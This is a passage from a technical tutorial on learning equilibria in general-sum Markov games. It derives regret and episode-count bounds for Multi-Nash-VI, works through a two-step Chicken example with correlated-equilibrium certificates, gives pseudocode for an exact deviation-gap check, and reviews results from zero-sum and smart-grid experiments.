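for some constants $c$ and $c'$. Each step back towards the start multiplies everything that came from later steps by $1+c/H$. Over the whole episode the factors multiply to at most $(1+c/H)^H$, which is less than $e^c$ for any horizon.

Dividing $c$ by $H$ keeps the product small. With $c=1$, it is $1.1^{10}\approx2.6$ for ten steps and $1.05^{20}\approx2.7$ for twenty. Without the division, each step would double the distance, and the product would be $2^{10}=1{,}024$ for ten steps and about a million for twenty.

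However, $e^c$ is small only if $c$ is small, and Liu and colleagues build $c$ from several other unspecified constants. With $c=10$ and $H=10$, the factor per step is 2 and the product is 1,024 again. Their bound still has the right dependence on $S$ and $H$, but its constant factor could be large. The general-sum algorithm avoids this multiplication because its larger bonus covers the whole error, so the extra terms add up instead.

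### Summing over episodes

Chen and colleagues describe regret for a single agent as the reward lost compared with an optimal policy. In a general-sum game, regret is instead the sum of the deviation gaps of the policies played. Each episode's gap is at most that episode's certificate, so a bound on the sum of the certificates also bounds the regret.

Certificates cannot stay large indefinitely, because playing the joint actions behind them lowers their bonuses. To turn the idea into a bound, Liu and colleagues move from expected bonuses to the bonuses of the joint actions that the players actually took. Let $s_h$ and $\mathbf a_h$ be the state and joint action at step $h$ of an episode. With the capped definition,

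$$\widetilde V_h(s_h)\le 3\beta_h+\zeta_h+\xi_h+\widetilde V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}).$$

The two new terms are noise:

$$\zeta_h=\sum_{\mathbf a}\pi_h(\mathbf a\mid s_h)\,\widetilde Q_h(s_h,\mathbf a)-\widetilde Q_h(s_h,\mathbf a_h),\qquad \xi_h=P_h\widetilde V_{h+1}(s_h,\mathbf a_h)-\widetilde V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}).$$

The first comes from drawing one joint action instead of averaging over all of them, and the second from reaching one next state instead of averaging over all possible ones. Each term has mean zero given everything that happened before the draw. Such terms are called martingale differences, and they largely cancel when summed. The Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which extends Hoeffding's inequality to such sequences, bounds the sum of the $T=KH$ terms of each kind by about $H\sqrt{T\iota}$ with high probability. Without a cap on $\widetilde V$, the terms could be much larger than $H$ and this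 bound would not follow.

What remains is the sum of $3\beta_h$ over all steps of all episodes. Each bonus is $cH\sqrt{S\iota}$ divided by the square root of a visit count. If the players take a joint action $n$ times at a given state and step, its count before each visit runs through $0,1,\dots,n-1$. Treating the count of 0 as 1, these visits contribute

$$1+1+\frac1{\sqrt2}+\dots+\frac1{\sqrt{n-1}}\;\le\;2\sqrt n .$$

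There are $HS\prod_iA_i$ combinations of step, state and joint action, and their visits add up to $T$. A sum of square roots with a fixed total is largest when all the numbers are equal, so

$$\sum\frac1{\sqrt N}\;\le\;2\sqrt{HS\prod_iA_i\,T}.$$

Liu and colleagues call this a pigeonhole argument in their zero-sum proof: the visits have only a limited number of places to go, so most of them must go where there have been many before. Multiplying by $3cH\sqrt{S\iota}$ gives a total of $6c\sqrt{H^3S^2\prod_iA_i\,T\iota}$. The noise is smaller by a factor of order $S\sqrt{H\prod_iA_i}$, which is 126 for ten states, ten steps and 16 joint actions. The regret is therefore of order

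$$\sqrt{H^3S^2\prod_iA_i\,T\iota}.$$

Dividing by $K$ and inserting $T=KH$ shows that the average certificate is of order $\sqrt{H^4S^2\prod_iA_i\,\iota/K}$. The smallest certificate is no larger than the average, so it is at most $\varepsilon$ after about

$$K=\frac{H^4S^2\prod_iA_i\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2}$$

episodes, up to a constant. This is Theorem 15 of Liu and colleagues. The bound is the same for all three kinds of equilibrium because only the upper-value lemma depends on the kind. An episode consists of $H$ transitions, so a count in single transitions has $H^5$ in place of $H^4$.

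A deviation gap can never exceed $H$, so the bound is informative only when it is below $H$. With $c=1$, the bound on the average certificate falls below $H$ only after $36H^2S^2\prod_iA_i\,\iota$ episodes, which is about 58 million for $S=H=\iota=10$ and 16 joint actions. From then on, each halving of the bound takes four times as many episodes.

The gaps also need not fall steadily, even though their sum is bounded. The solver may switch late in the run to an equilibrium that leads through rarely visited states, which raises the certificate again. The bound only limits how often this can happen.

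Learning can be much faster if the players visit few of the possible combinations. The pigeonhole bound still holds if we replace $HS\prod_iA_i$ with the number of combinations the players have visited at least once. For example, a million visits spread evenly over 10,000 combinations give a bound of 200,000 on the sum of $1/\sqrt N$, but spreading them over only 100 combinations lowers the bound to 20,000. The number of joint actions therefore matters less in a game where the solver's policies never use most of them.

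In zero-sum games, the $H^2S\iota/N$ part of the bonus matters only early on, as the same count of visits shows. Over a million visits to one joint action, $1/\sqrt N$ sums to about 2,000, while $1/N$ sums to only about 14. This part's total contribution to the regret, $H^3S^2AB\,\iota^2$, grows only logarithmically with the number of episodes. The main term, $\sqrt{H^3SAB\,T\iota}$, overtakes it after $H^3S^3AB\,\iota^3$ steps. With $S=H=\iota=10$ and $AB=16$, this takes 16 billion steps, or 1.6 billion episodes.

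### Where each factor comes from

A rough calculation gives the same result and shows where each factor comes from. If the $K$ visits made at each step over $K$ episodes are spread evenly over states and joint actions, each combination has $K/(S\prod_iA_i)$ visits. Its bonus is then $H\sqrt{S\iota}\cdot\sqrt{S\prod_iA_i/K}$, and an episode has $H$ such bonuses. Setting their sum equal to $\varepsilon$ and squaring both sides gives $K=H^4S^2\iota\prod_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$.

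| Factor in the number of episodes | Source |
|---|---|
| $H^2$ | Values range from 0 to $H$, so the bonus is proportional to $H$ |
| $H^2$ | The bonuses of $H$ steps add up |
| $S$ | The bonus contains $\sqrt S$ because its target depends on the data |
| $S$ | The visits at each step are spread over $S$ states |
| $\prod_iA_i$ | The visits in each state are spread over all joint actions |
| $\iota$ | The error bounds must hold for all combinations and visit counts at once |
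| $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Errors shrink like one over the square root of the visit count |

Of the two devices that work in zero-sum games, the auxiliary bonus removes the factor of $S$ that comes from the bonus, and the use of variances removes one factor of $H$ from the first row. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality extends the saving from variances within one episode to the whole run, because $\sum \sqrt{\sigma^2/N} \le \sqrt{\left(\sum \sigma^2\right)\left(\sum 1/N\right)}$, where $\sigma^2$ denotes the variances.

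Pooling visits across steps, where the environment allows it, removes a factor of $H$ from the second row. None of these changes removes the factor $\prod_iA_i$, because the learner keeps a separate count for every joint action.

### A version with unknown rewards and explicit constants

*Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* does this calculation with the cap and writes out every constant. Before learning starts, each player fixes a weight for every objective, which turns its rewards into a single number. The algorithm computes a Nash equilibrium at each state, and its bonus is the sum of the reward and transition parts given earlier.

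For each episode, let $\mu$ be the expected sum of bonuses when the players follow that episode's policy in the real environment, with each bonus capped at $H$. If the error bounds for rewards and transitions hold, the paper proves that

$$\text{deviation gap}\le2\mu\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{certificate}\le3\mu .$$

The bounds differ because the deviation gap involves the true value of obeying, while the certificate involves the lower value. The upper value exceeds the true value of obeying by at most one bonus and one estimation error per step, and the error is no larger than the bonus. The difference between the upper and lower values contains two bonuses per step, and replacing $\hat P$ with $P$ adds the transition part of a third. The reward part of the third bonus is not needed because the upper and lower values use the same reward estimate, so its error cancels. The learner can compute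 only the certificate, since $\mu$ depends on the unknown transition probabilities.

The paper treats the noise more simply than Liu and colleagues do, by comparing the expected and actual sums of bonuses once per episode instead of tracking two noise terms at every step. The sum for one episode can be as large as $H^2$, so the noise over $K$ episodes is of order $H^2\sqrt K$. The step-by-step version gives $H^{3/2}\sqrt K$, and both are small compared with the bonuses.

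With probability at least $1-\delta$, the smallest certificate after $K$ episodes is at most

$$15\sqrt2\,H^2S\sqrt{\frac{\prod_iA_i\,L}{K}},$$

so $450H^4S^2\prod_iA_i\,L/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. The numbers of players and objectives enter $L$ only through a logarithm, although the number of players also affects $\prod_iA_i$. Unknown rewards therefore do not change the rate.

For $S=H=L=10$, 16 joint actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the formula gives 7.2 trillion episodes, compared with 16 billion when every constant is 1. Much of the difference comes from rounding. To get a short formula, the proof replaces the reward part of the bonus with the transition part, which is about 32 times as large here. Keeping the two parts separate and using the paper's unrounded expression with $\delta=0.05$ lowers the requirement to about 1.2 trillion. But $L$ is larger than 10 in practice. For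 two players with one objective each, its definition gives about 45, which raises the short formula's requirement to 32 trillion episodes.

The paper proves these bounds only for Nash equilibria, but they should also hold for CEs. The proof uses the Nash property only to show that the upper values bound the value of every deviation, and the CE property of the stage game gives the same bound for strategy modifications. The rest of the calculation applies to any joint policy, whether or not the players randomize independently.

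## A two-step game worked with numbers

One backward pass through a two-player game with $H=2$ can be worked out by hand. Suppose 64 episodes are complete and the learner is about to plan the next one. At step 1 there is one state, each player has a single action, and the reward is 0. The next state was $x$ in 28 episodes and $y$ in 36, although the true probability of each is 1/2. At $y$ each player again has a single action and receives 0.5. At $x$ they play Chicken, in which each player either gives way (C) or dares (D).

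### What the learner has seen

The learner does not know the rewards in this example, so it uses the average observed reward in place of $r$. A bonus of $0.24/\sqrt N$ covers the errors in the reward and transition estimates. The table shows the data for state $x$, with player 1's number first.

| Joint action at $x$ | Visits | Observed payoffs | Bonus | Upper values | Lower values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
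| (C, C) | 9 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.68, 0.68 | 0.52, 0.52 |
| (C, D) | 9 | 0.2, 0.7 | 0.08 | 0.28, 0.78 | 0.12, 0.62 |
| (D, C) | 9 | 0.7, 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.78, 0.28 | 0.62, 0.12 |
| (D, D) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0.24 | 0.24, 0.24 | 0, 0 |

The observed payoffs equal the true averages in the first three rows. The reward for (D, D) is random and averages 0.15 for each player, but its only sample was 0. The lower value for (D, D) would be −0.24 without the floor at 0.

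The bonus used here is far smaller than the theory requires. For this game, with a failure probability of 0.05, the formula in *Game-Theoretic Understandings of Multi-Agent Systems with Multiple Objectives* gives a bonus of about $23.5/\sqrt N$, which would leave every upper value at the cap of 2.

The small bonus still covers the estimation errors in these data. The largest reward error is 0.15, on (D, D), where the bonus is 0.24. At step 1 the learner underestimates the probability of $x$ by 0.0625. Every true payoff at $x$ lies between 0.15 and 0.7, so the value of any policy or deviation there is within 0.35 of the 0.5 at $y$. The error in the average is therefore at most $0.0625\times0.35\approx0.022$, which is below the step 1 bonus of $0.24/\sqrt{64}=0.03$.

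### Planning without bonuses

Aumann used the same game, with payoffs ten times as large, to illustrate correlated equilibria. In his example, each outcome except (D, D) has probability 1/3. With the payoffs used here, each player's expected payoff is then 0.5, which is more than the 0.45 they would get by tossing a coin to decide who dares and who gives way.

Under the observed payoffs this distribution is a CE, and every incentive constraint holds strictly. A player told C knows that the other is equally likely to have been told C or D, so obeying yields $(0.6+0.2)/2=0.4$ in expectation and switching to D yields $(0.7+0)/2=0.35$. A player told D knows that the other was told C, so obeying yields 0.7 and switching to C yields 0.6.

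With the true payoff of 0.15 for (D, D), however, switching from C to D is worth $(0.7+0.15)/2=0.425$. The player gains 0.025 each time it hears C, which happens two thirds of the time, so its expected gain at $x$ is 0.0167. The players reach $x$ half of the time, so the expected gain from the start of the episode is half as large.

A learner that picks the CE with the highest total payoff would do worse. Under the observed payoffs, that CE gives (C, C) probability 1/2 and the two outcomes with a single daring player 1/4 each. A player told C seems indifferent under these payoffs, but under the true payoffs would gain 0.0375 in expectation at $x$ by switching to D. More episodes would not reveal the mistake, because neither distribution recommends (D, D) and players who follow the recommendations would never sample it again.

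Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, study games whose payoffs are estimated from simulations. They show that in a Nash equilibrium of the estimated game, a player can have a real gain from deviating only if the estimates understate the payoff of the deviation or overstate the payoff of equilibrium play. The same reasoning applies to the CE here. In Aumann's distribution, the estimated payoffs give a player told C an advantage of 0.05 for obeying. The estimates understate the payoff at (D, D) by 0.15, and a player who switched to D would end up there half the time, so they understate the payoff of deviating by 0.075. Subtracting the 0.05 advantage leaves a real gain of 0.025 from deviating.

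### Planning with bonuses

The learner applies the CE constraints to the upper values. Under Aumann's distribution, a player told to play C expects $(0.68+0.28)/2=0.48$ from obeying and $(0.78+0.24)/2=0.51$ from switching. Switching is better, so the distribution violates the constraints and the learner has to find another one.

Let the learner look for the symmetric CE with the highest total of upper values. It gives no weight to (D, D), which has the lowest total and does not help to satisfy the constraint on a player told C. Write $a$ for the probability of (C, C) and $b$ for the probability of each outcome with a single daring player. A player told C will obey if

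$$0.68a+0.28b\;\ge\;0.78a+0.24b,$$

which means $a\le0.4b$. The total is higher at (C, C) than at the other two outcomes, 1.36 against 1.06, so the learner makes $a$ as large as the constraint allows. Together with $a+2b=1$ this gives $a=1/6$ and $b=5/12$. A player told D has no reason to switch, because 0.78 exceeds 0.68.

This distribution is also an exact CE under the true payoffs. A player told C believes that the other will give way with probability 2/7. Obeying is then worth 0.314 and switching 0.307. After D, the values are 0.7 and 0.6. Each player expects

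$$\tfrac16\cdot0.6+\tfrac5{12}(0.2+0.7)=0.475 .$$

If the learner had known the true payoff of (D, D), it could have chosen probabilities of 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, which are worth 0.48 to each player. The missing data therefore reduced each player's value at $x$ by 0.005.

The bonuses also overstate the payoffs of the recommended outcomes, the second kind of error that Lanier and colleagues describe. This error is harmless here because the upper values overstate every alternative at least as much, exceeding the true payoffs by 0.09 at (D, D) and by 0.08 everywhere else. Any CE of the inflated game that puts no probability on (D, D) is therefore also a CE of the true game at $x$.

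### Carrying the values back to step 1

The learner averages the upper and lower values at $x$ over the chosen distribution, then combines them with the values at $y$. Both players have the same values because the distribution is symmetric.

| Calculation | Upper value | Lower value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| State $y$: $0.5\pm0.24/\sqrt{36}$ | 0.540 | 0.460 | 0.080 |
| State $x$, upper: $\tfrac16\cdot0.68+\tfrac5{12}(0.28+0.78)$ | 0.555 | | |
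| State $x$, lower: $\tfrac16\cdot0.52+\tfrac5{12}(0.12+0.62)$ | | 0.395 | 0.160 |
| Step 1, upper: $0.4375\cdot0.555+0.5625\cdot0.54+0.03$ | 0.577 | | |
| Step 1, lower: $0.4375\cdot0.395+0.5625\cdot0.46-0.03$ | | 0.402 | 0.175 |

The certificate is 0.175. It consists of two bonuses at step 1 and the average difference at step 2:

$$0.175=0.06+0.4375\times0.16+0.5625\times0.08 .$$

The three terms are 0.06, 0.07 and 0.045. State $y$ contributes about a quarter of the certificate, even though the players have nothing to decide there, because the reward estimate there is still uncertain.

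No player can gain by deviating at $x$, and there is nothing to change elsewhere, so the best-deviation value at the start equals the value of obeying, and the true deviation gap is 0. With the true probabilities, both values are $0.5\times0.475+0.5\times0.5=0.4875$, which lies between 0.402 and 0.577. The certificate only shows that the gap is at most 0.175, and it could not give a tighter bound with such wide bonuses.

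### The bonus on (D, D)

The learner rejected Aumann's distribution because of the bonus of 0.24 on (D, D), but this bonus does not appear in the certificate. If (D, D) had the same bonus of 0.08 as the other outcomes, switching after C would have an upper value of only $(0.78+0.08)/2=0.43$, and the distribution would have passed. The certificate would still be 0.175, since every outcome that either distribution uses has a difference of 0.16. But its guarantee would depend on an upper value of 0.08 for an outcome that is worth 0.15.

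The bonus does enter the certificate if the players use (D, D). Suppose the learner instead computes a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the inflated game. Each player then gives way with probability 2/7, independently of the other, and both dare about half the time. The upper value at $x$ is 0.394 and the lower value is 0.193, so the difference rises to 0.201 and the certificate to 0.193. Deviating also brings a small real gain, because daring looks slightly better than it is: the upper value of (D, D) is 0.09 too high, while that of giving way to a daring player is only 0.08 too high. A player who always gave way would gain 0.005 at $x$, or about 0.003 from the start, which is well below the certificate.

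The learner that uses the CE will eventually return to (D, D) as well. Its policy recommends (C, D) and (D, C) most of the time, so their bonuses shrink while the bonus on (D, D) stays at 0.24. After 36 visits to (C, D), a player who gives way to one who dares has an upper value of $0.2+0.04=0.24$, the same as at (D, D). Once (C, D) and (D, C) have each had more than 36 visits, daring has the higher upper value whatever the other player does. (D, D) is then the only CE of the inflated game, so the learner must play it. Reaching this point would take roughly 120 more episodes if the observed averages stayed the same.

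If the samples of (D, D) then average 0.15, about eight of them bring its upper value down to $0.15+0.24/\sqrt8\approx0.235$. This is just below the upper value of giving way, so the learner can recommend C again. A single unlucky sample therefore delays the discovery of the true payoff, but the bonus keeps the delay from becoming permanent.

### Playing without a shared signal

The result depends on the players correlating their actions at $x$. Each hears C with probability $1/6+5/12=7/12$. If they draw independently with these probabilities, both dare with probability $(5/12)^2$, or about 17% of the time, although the joint policy never recommends this. The true payoff of each player becomes

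$$\frac{49\cdot0.6+35\cdot(0.2+0.7)+25\cdot0.15}{144}\approx0.449,$$

compared with 0.475 under the joint policy. The independent draws are not an equilibrium either. A player who always dares expects

$$\tfrac7{12}\cdot0.7+\tfrac5{12}\cdot0.15\approx0.471,$$

and so gains about 0.022 at $x$, or 0.011 from the start.

The original certificate does not apply to independent play, even though the gain from deviating happens to be smaller than 0.175. The best deviation still has an upper value of 0.555 at $x$, because the payoff from always daring depends only on how often the other player gives way. But the lower value of following the policy falls from 0.395 to 0.357. A valid certificate for the independent policy would be 0.192.

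The recommendations must also stay private, as with the traffic light. A player who saw both would dare whenever both were C, and would gain 0.0167 in expectation at $x$.

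## Choosing the policy to return and checking it

Multi-Nash-VI computes a new joint policy in every episode and returns the one with the smallest certificate. Anyone using that policy should know which deviations the certificate rules out. They should also test the policy where they can, because a coding error or an undersized bonus can give a bad policy a small certificate.

### The policy with the smallest certificate

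The regret bound limits the average deviation gap of the $K$ policies. At least one policy has a gap no larger than the average, but the learner cannot identify it because the gaps are not observed. Liu and colleagues mention the standard remedy, *online-to-batch conversion*. In its simplest form, the learner returns the policy of a randomly chosen episode. The expected gap is then the average gap, and the probability that the returned policy's gap is more than three times the average is at most one third.

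Certificates make the random draw unnecessary, because the learner can compute them. If $c_k$ is the certificate in episode $k$, then

$$\mathrm{gap}_{\mathrm{CE}}(\pi^{\mathrm{out}})\;\le\;\min_k c_k\;\le\;\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K c_k .$$

For example, if the certificates are 4, 2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.6, their average is 1.6, but the returned policy has the smallest certificate, so its gap is at most 0.5. Because the smallest certificate cannot exceed the average, the earlier bound on the average also bounds the returned policy's gap.

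With probability at least $1-p$, the certificates of all $K$ episodes are valid at once, so the smallest one is valid too, even though choosing the smallest of many noisy estimates usually favors those that are too low by chance. For the same reason, the learner can stop as soon as a certificate falls below the desired $\varepsilon$, if it set the bonus using the largest number of episodes it might play.

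The policy with the smallest certificate need not have the smallest gap. In the two-step game above, the policy had a certificate of 0.175 and a gap of 0. Later data can sometimes tighten the bound. To recheck a fixed policy $\pi$, the learner takes the latest model and visit counts and computes

$$\overline D_{h,i}(s)=\sum_{a_i}\max_b\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\pi_h(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)\,\min\bigl\{(r_{h,i}+\hat P_h\overline D_{h+1,i}+\beta)(s,b,\mathbf a_{-i}),\,H\bigr\},$$

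using $H$ for joint actions that nobody has tried. It also recomputes the lower values of $\pi$. The largest difference at the start state is a valid bound on the gap, by the same induction as before. It can be larger than the original certificate, because $\pi$ may no longer be an equilibrium of the new upper values. Both bounds hold, so the learner can report the smaller one.

### One policy or a mixture of past policies

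The returned policy is a single table of probabilities for each step and state. Many model-free methods instead return a mixture of the policies they used during learning, which Liu and colleagues call inconvenient to store and execute. Mu, Chen and Jia (2026), in *Exploiting Aggregate Feedback for Decentralized Equilibrium Learning in Markov Games*, describe how players run such a mixture:

1. The players draw a past episode at random.
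2. In the current state, they look up the last completed block of visits to that state before the drawn episode.
3. They draw one of those visits and act as they would have acted in its episode.
4. At the next step they repeat the lookup, starting from the newly drawn episode.

All players have to make the same draws, so they need a shared random seed and a record of their past policies. The guarantee also assumes that a deviating player does not base its choice on the hidden draws.

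Simplifying a mixture by averaging its policies state by state can reduce the reward it earns. Suppose one policy leads to state $x$ and earns 1 there, but would earn nothing in state $y$. Another leads to $y$ and earns 1 there, but would earn nothing in $x$. Drawing one of them at the start and following it throughout always earns 1. An equal state-by-state average reaches each state half of the time and picks the right action there half of the time, so it earns 0.5 on average.

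Multi-Nash-VI does not need a mixture, because the single policy with the smallest certificate has a bound at least as good as that of choosing one of its $K$ policies at random.

### The scope of the certificate

With probability at least $1-p$, no player can gain more than the certificate from the start state by changing its own actions while the others follow their recommendations.

Large gains may remain in rarely reached states. If a player could gain 5 in such a state, but the players get there only once in 1,000 episodes whatever that player does, this adds just 0.005 to the gap. The learner can look for such states because $\overline V_{h,i}(s)-\underline V_{h,i}(s)$ bounds player $i$'s gain when play starts from state $s$ at step $h$. This difference will usually be large in rarely visited states, so starting the players there is risky.

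A small certificate does not imply a good or fair outcome. At the crossing, the certificate can approach 0 for the equilibria in which the first driver always goes, the first driver always stops, or both drivers follow the traffic light. The lower values at the start state are more informative about the outcome, since each player can expect at least that much from obeying. Among policies with acceptable certificates, one can choose the policy with the highest total of lower values, or with the highest value for the worst-off player.

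The certificate also covers only deviations by a single player. In a single round in the rich environment, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. The only CE is therefore for both to defect, which earns them nothing. Its gap is 0, although both players would gain 2 if they switched to cooperation together. In other games, two players might gain from a joint deviation at a third player's expense.

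### Certificates for games with hidden information

Zhang and Sandholm (2021), in *Finding and Certifying (Near-)Optimal Strategies in Black-Box Extensive-Form Games*, compute similar certificates for *extensive-form games*. Such a game is a tree of all possible histories in which players may not know exactly where they are, as in poker. The learner can only play the game from start to finish in a simulator. It stores the part of the tree it has seen, with upper and lower bounds on the payoffs. A player's certified gap is the value of its best deviation under the upper bounds minus the value of following the strategy under the lower bounds.

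The strategy can be arbitrary in the unexplored part of the tree because the bounds already allow for the best and worst outcomes there. The same is true of Multi-Nash-VI's policy in unvisited states. The bonuses are also similar, since at a chance event Zhang and Sandholm use the sum form given earlier, with the number of possible outcomes in place of $S$ and the range of payoffs still possible in place of $H$.

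Their failure probability after $t$ plays is at most $2/t^2$, while Multi-Nash-VI's is a fixed $p$ for the whole run. They also prove that no method with guarantees of this kind can certify gaps smaller than the order of $\sqrt{\log t/t}$. The proof uses a choice between a payoff of exactly 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 with a probability just above or below 1/2. It takes many trials to determine reliably enough whether that probability is above or below 1/2.

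These certificates cover Nash equilibria and CCEs, but not CEs. A tree is also an inefficient way to represent a Markov game, because it treats every path to a state separately. With ten states and 16 joint actions, there can be $160^4$ histories, or about 655 million, before the fifth step.

### An exact check

Developers often have a simulator whose transition probabilities they know, even though the learner does not. They can then compute the true gap by applying the earlier backward equation for the best-deviation value to the true probabilities:

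```
for every player i:
    V(s) = D(s) = 0 for every state s       # after the last step
    for h = H, H-1, ..., 1:
        for every state s:
            for every joint action a:
                obey(a)    = r[h,i](s,a) + Σ_s' P[h](s'|s,a) * V(s')
                deviate(a) = r[h,i](s,a) + Σ_s' P[h](s'|s,a) * D(s')
            newV(s) = Σ_a π[h](a|s) * obey(a)
            newD(s) = 0
            for every recommendation c to player i:
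                for every action b of player i:
                    score(b) = Σ_a_-i π[h](c,a_-i|s) * deviate(b,a_-i)
                best[h,i](s,c) = the action b with the highest score
                newD(s) = newD(s) + the highest score
        V = newV;  D = newD
    gap[i] = D(s1) - V(s1)

exact gap = max over i of gap[i]
```

Here `score(b)` is player $i$'s expected return after hearing $c$ and playing $b$, multiplied by the probability of hearing $c$. For a CCE, the check adds up the scores over all recommendations before choosing the best $b$. It takes about as much computation as one planning pass but needs no linear programs. The table `best` also records the most profitable deviation, which helps explain a large gap.

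The earlier examples can serve as tests of the code. The traffic light should have a CE gap of 0. The altered light should have a CE gap of 0.1 and a CCE gap of −0.125. The gap should be 1 for the two players who always cooperate over two steps, and about 0.0083 for Aumann's distribution in the two-step game.

The exact gap should not exceed the certificate. A stricter test is to check that, at every step and state, the lower value is at most $V$ and the upper value is at least $D$.

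### Failures and their causes

| Symptom | Likely causes | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| The exact gap is larger than the certificate | Bonus too small, CCE solver used for a CE, or another coding error | Upper values and exact deviation values, from the last step backwards |
| The certificate stays near $H$ | Constants too large, or policies that keep leading to rarely visited states | Visit counts and bonuses of the joint actions that $\pi$ plays |
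| The certificate is small, but players gain by deviating in use | Independent draws, recommendations that other players can see, or a changed environment | Frequencies of joint actions, and fresh trials of unused ones |

A correct program can also produce a gap above the certificate, but with probability at most $p$. If this happens in several independent runs, the program probably has an error. The best place to look is the latest step with a violation. If the upper value of a joint action is too low at that step, the error is in the bonus, the cap or the learned model. If those values are high enough but the state's upper value is not, the computed distribution is not an equilibrium of the stage game.

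Errors may come from the solver itself. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning* compares several programs for finding Nash equilibria on 1,000 random zero-sum games with six actions per player. Some could not solve every game, and one iterative method solved them all but less accurately. The equilibrium constraints are therefore worth checking after every solver call.

A certificate near $H$ may just mean that the run is too short. With the earlier example bonus of $100/\sqrt N$ and $H=10$, a player whose true value is 5 has an upper value of 10 and a lower value of 0 until the joint actions in the policy have about 40,000 visits each. If some of these joint actions have far fewer visits after a long run, insufficient exploration is keeping the certificate large. Otherwise, the developer can try the smaller valid forms of the bonus.

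A change in the environment can be hard to notice if it affects only a joint action that the policy never uses. Suppose the players in the two-step game follow the policy from the worked example, and the payoff when both dare rises from 0.15 to 0.3. A player told to give way would now gain 0.1 by daring, or about 0.029 in expectation from the start of the game. Players who obey never both dare, so their rewards stay the same. To detect the change, someone has to try the unused joint action again.

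### Tests on small zero-sum games

The published tests closest to Multi-Nash-VI are in two-player zero-sum games. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (Ding, Su and colleagues, 2022) introduced Nash-DQN, a neural-network method related to Nash-VI, and a variant called Nash-DQN-Exploiter. During learning, the variant trains an opponent to exploit the main player's weaknesses, so that the main player gathers data where it plays badly.

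*Reinforcement Learning* reports tests of these methods on two randomly generated games, one with three states, three actions per player and three steps, and a larger one with six of each. In the versions without neural networks, the players took random actions half the time, and an exact calculation like the one above measured how much an opponent could gain. Nash-VI reduced this gain much faster than three methods that repeatedly train a best reply to earlier opponents, especially in the larger game.

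This is evidence for planning with an equilibrium at each state, but not for optimism, because the tested version of Nash-VI had no bonus. Random actions are also likely to explore such games well, because even the larger game has only 1,296 combinations of step, state and joint action, and its random transitions should make most states easy to reach.

The neural-network version of each method trained for 50,000 episodes. A single-agent learner, the *exploiter*, then trained for 30,000 episodes against the finished policy. The table shows the exploiter's estimated gain, where lower is better.

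| Method | Smaller game | Larger game |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.448 | 1.239 |
| Fictitious self-play | 0.379 | 0.694 |
| Neural fictitious self-play | 0.317 | 0.379 |
| Policy-space response oracles | 0.134 | 0.569 |
| Nash-DQN | 0.096 | 0.017 |
| Nash-DQN-Exploiter | 0.020 | 0.071 |
| Exact Nash equilibrium | −0.027 | −0.082 |

The last row shows the measurement error. A perfect exploiter would score 0 against an exact equilibrium, so the exploiter used here fell short by 0.027 and 0.082. In the larger game, the shortfall exceeds the difference between Nash-DQN and its variant, so the test doesn't show which is better. Their lead over the other methods in that game is much larger.

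A trained exploiter can prove that a policy is weak, but a policy it fails to beat may still be exploitable. The thesis also reports tests on six video games, and in the boxing game the exploiter scored −90 against Nash-DQN. The game is symmetric, so a best reply would score at least 0. The exploiter was therefore far from a best reply, and its score puts no upper limit on what a better opponent could gain. A certificate does give an upper bound on the gap, but that bound may be far too high.

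### The smart-grid study

Mu and colleagues measured deviation gaps in a general-sum game with ten households that both use and generate electricity. In each of five periods, every household chooses to consume 2, 3 or 4 kilowatt-hours. The price rises with the total amount purchased, and a shared battery links one period to the next. The households learned using a model-free method from the V-learning family for 20,000 episodes, with five random seeds.

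The table shows average results over the seeds. The gaps are CCE gaps, on a scale where 0.1 corresponds to 1 yuan.

| Policy | Gap | Reward per household (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| New algorithm, current policy | 0.3321 | 12.87 |
| New algorithm, mixture of past policies | 0.1375 | not reported |
| Earlier V-learning method, current policy | 0.3640 | 12.85 |
| Independent deep Q-learning | 0.8122 | 14.63 |
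| Fixed rule that follows renewable output | 1.6776 | 13.00 |

The new algorithm's current policy has a gap 9% smaller than the earlier method's. Returning the mixture instead of the current policy reduces the gap much more, by 59%. Mu and colleagues do not report a mixture gap for the earlier method, so it is unclear whether the new algorithm also produces a better mixture.

The mixture's gap corresponds to about 1.4 yuan, or 11% of the average reward under the current policy, so a household could still gain noticeably by deviating. The method's theoretical guarantee is too loose to be useful at this scale. With its unspecified constant set to 1 and a failure probability of 0.05, it would bound the gap by about 21, but no gap in this game can exceed 5.

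Independent deep Q-learning earned the households the most reward, but it left at least one of them with a large incentive to deviate, so the gap does not measure welfare.

### A test that is still missing

None of these experiments uses the CE version of Multi-Nash-VI with its theoretical bonus. The zero-sum tests are for Nash equilibria and use random actions for exploration, and the smart-grid study uses a model-free method and measures only CCE gaps.

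Such a test seems feasible on a small game. Suppose a general-sum game has two players, six states, six actions per player and six steps, with $p=0.05$. If visits are spread evenly, the sum form of the bonus with $H-h$ in place of $H$ brings the certificate down to 1, out of a possible 6, after about 2.8 million episodes. Solving all 36 stage games in every episode would take about 42 hours at the 1.5 milliseconds per game that *Reinforcement Learning* reports for a fast zero-sum solver, and probably longer for CEs. Planning only once every 100 episodes would cut the 42 hours to less than half an hour, and every certificate would remain valid. The exact check could then show how far the certificates exceed the true gaps.

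## Choosing between a joint model and its alternatives

Multi-Nash-VI learns the transition probabilities of every joint action by playing whole episodes. Other methods can need far less data when there are many players, when a simulator can start from any state, or when the same environment is used with many reward functions, though they have drawbacks of their own.

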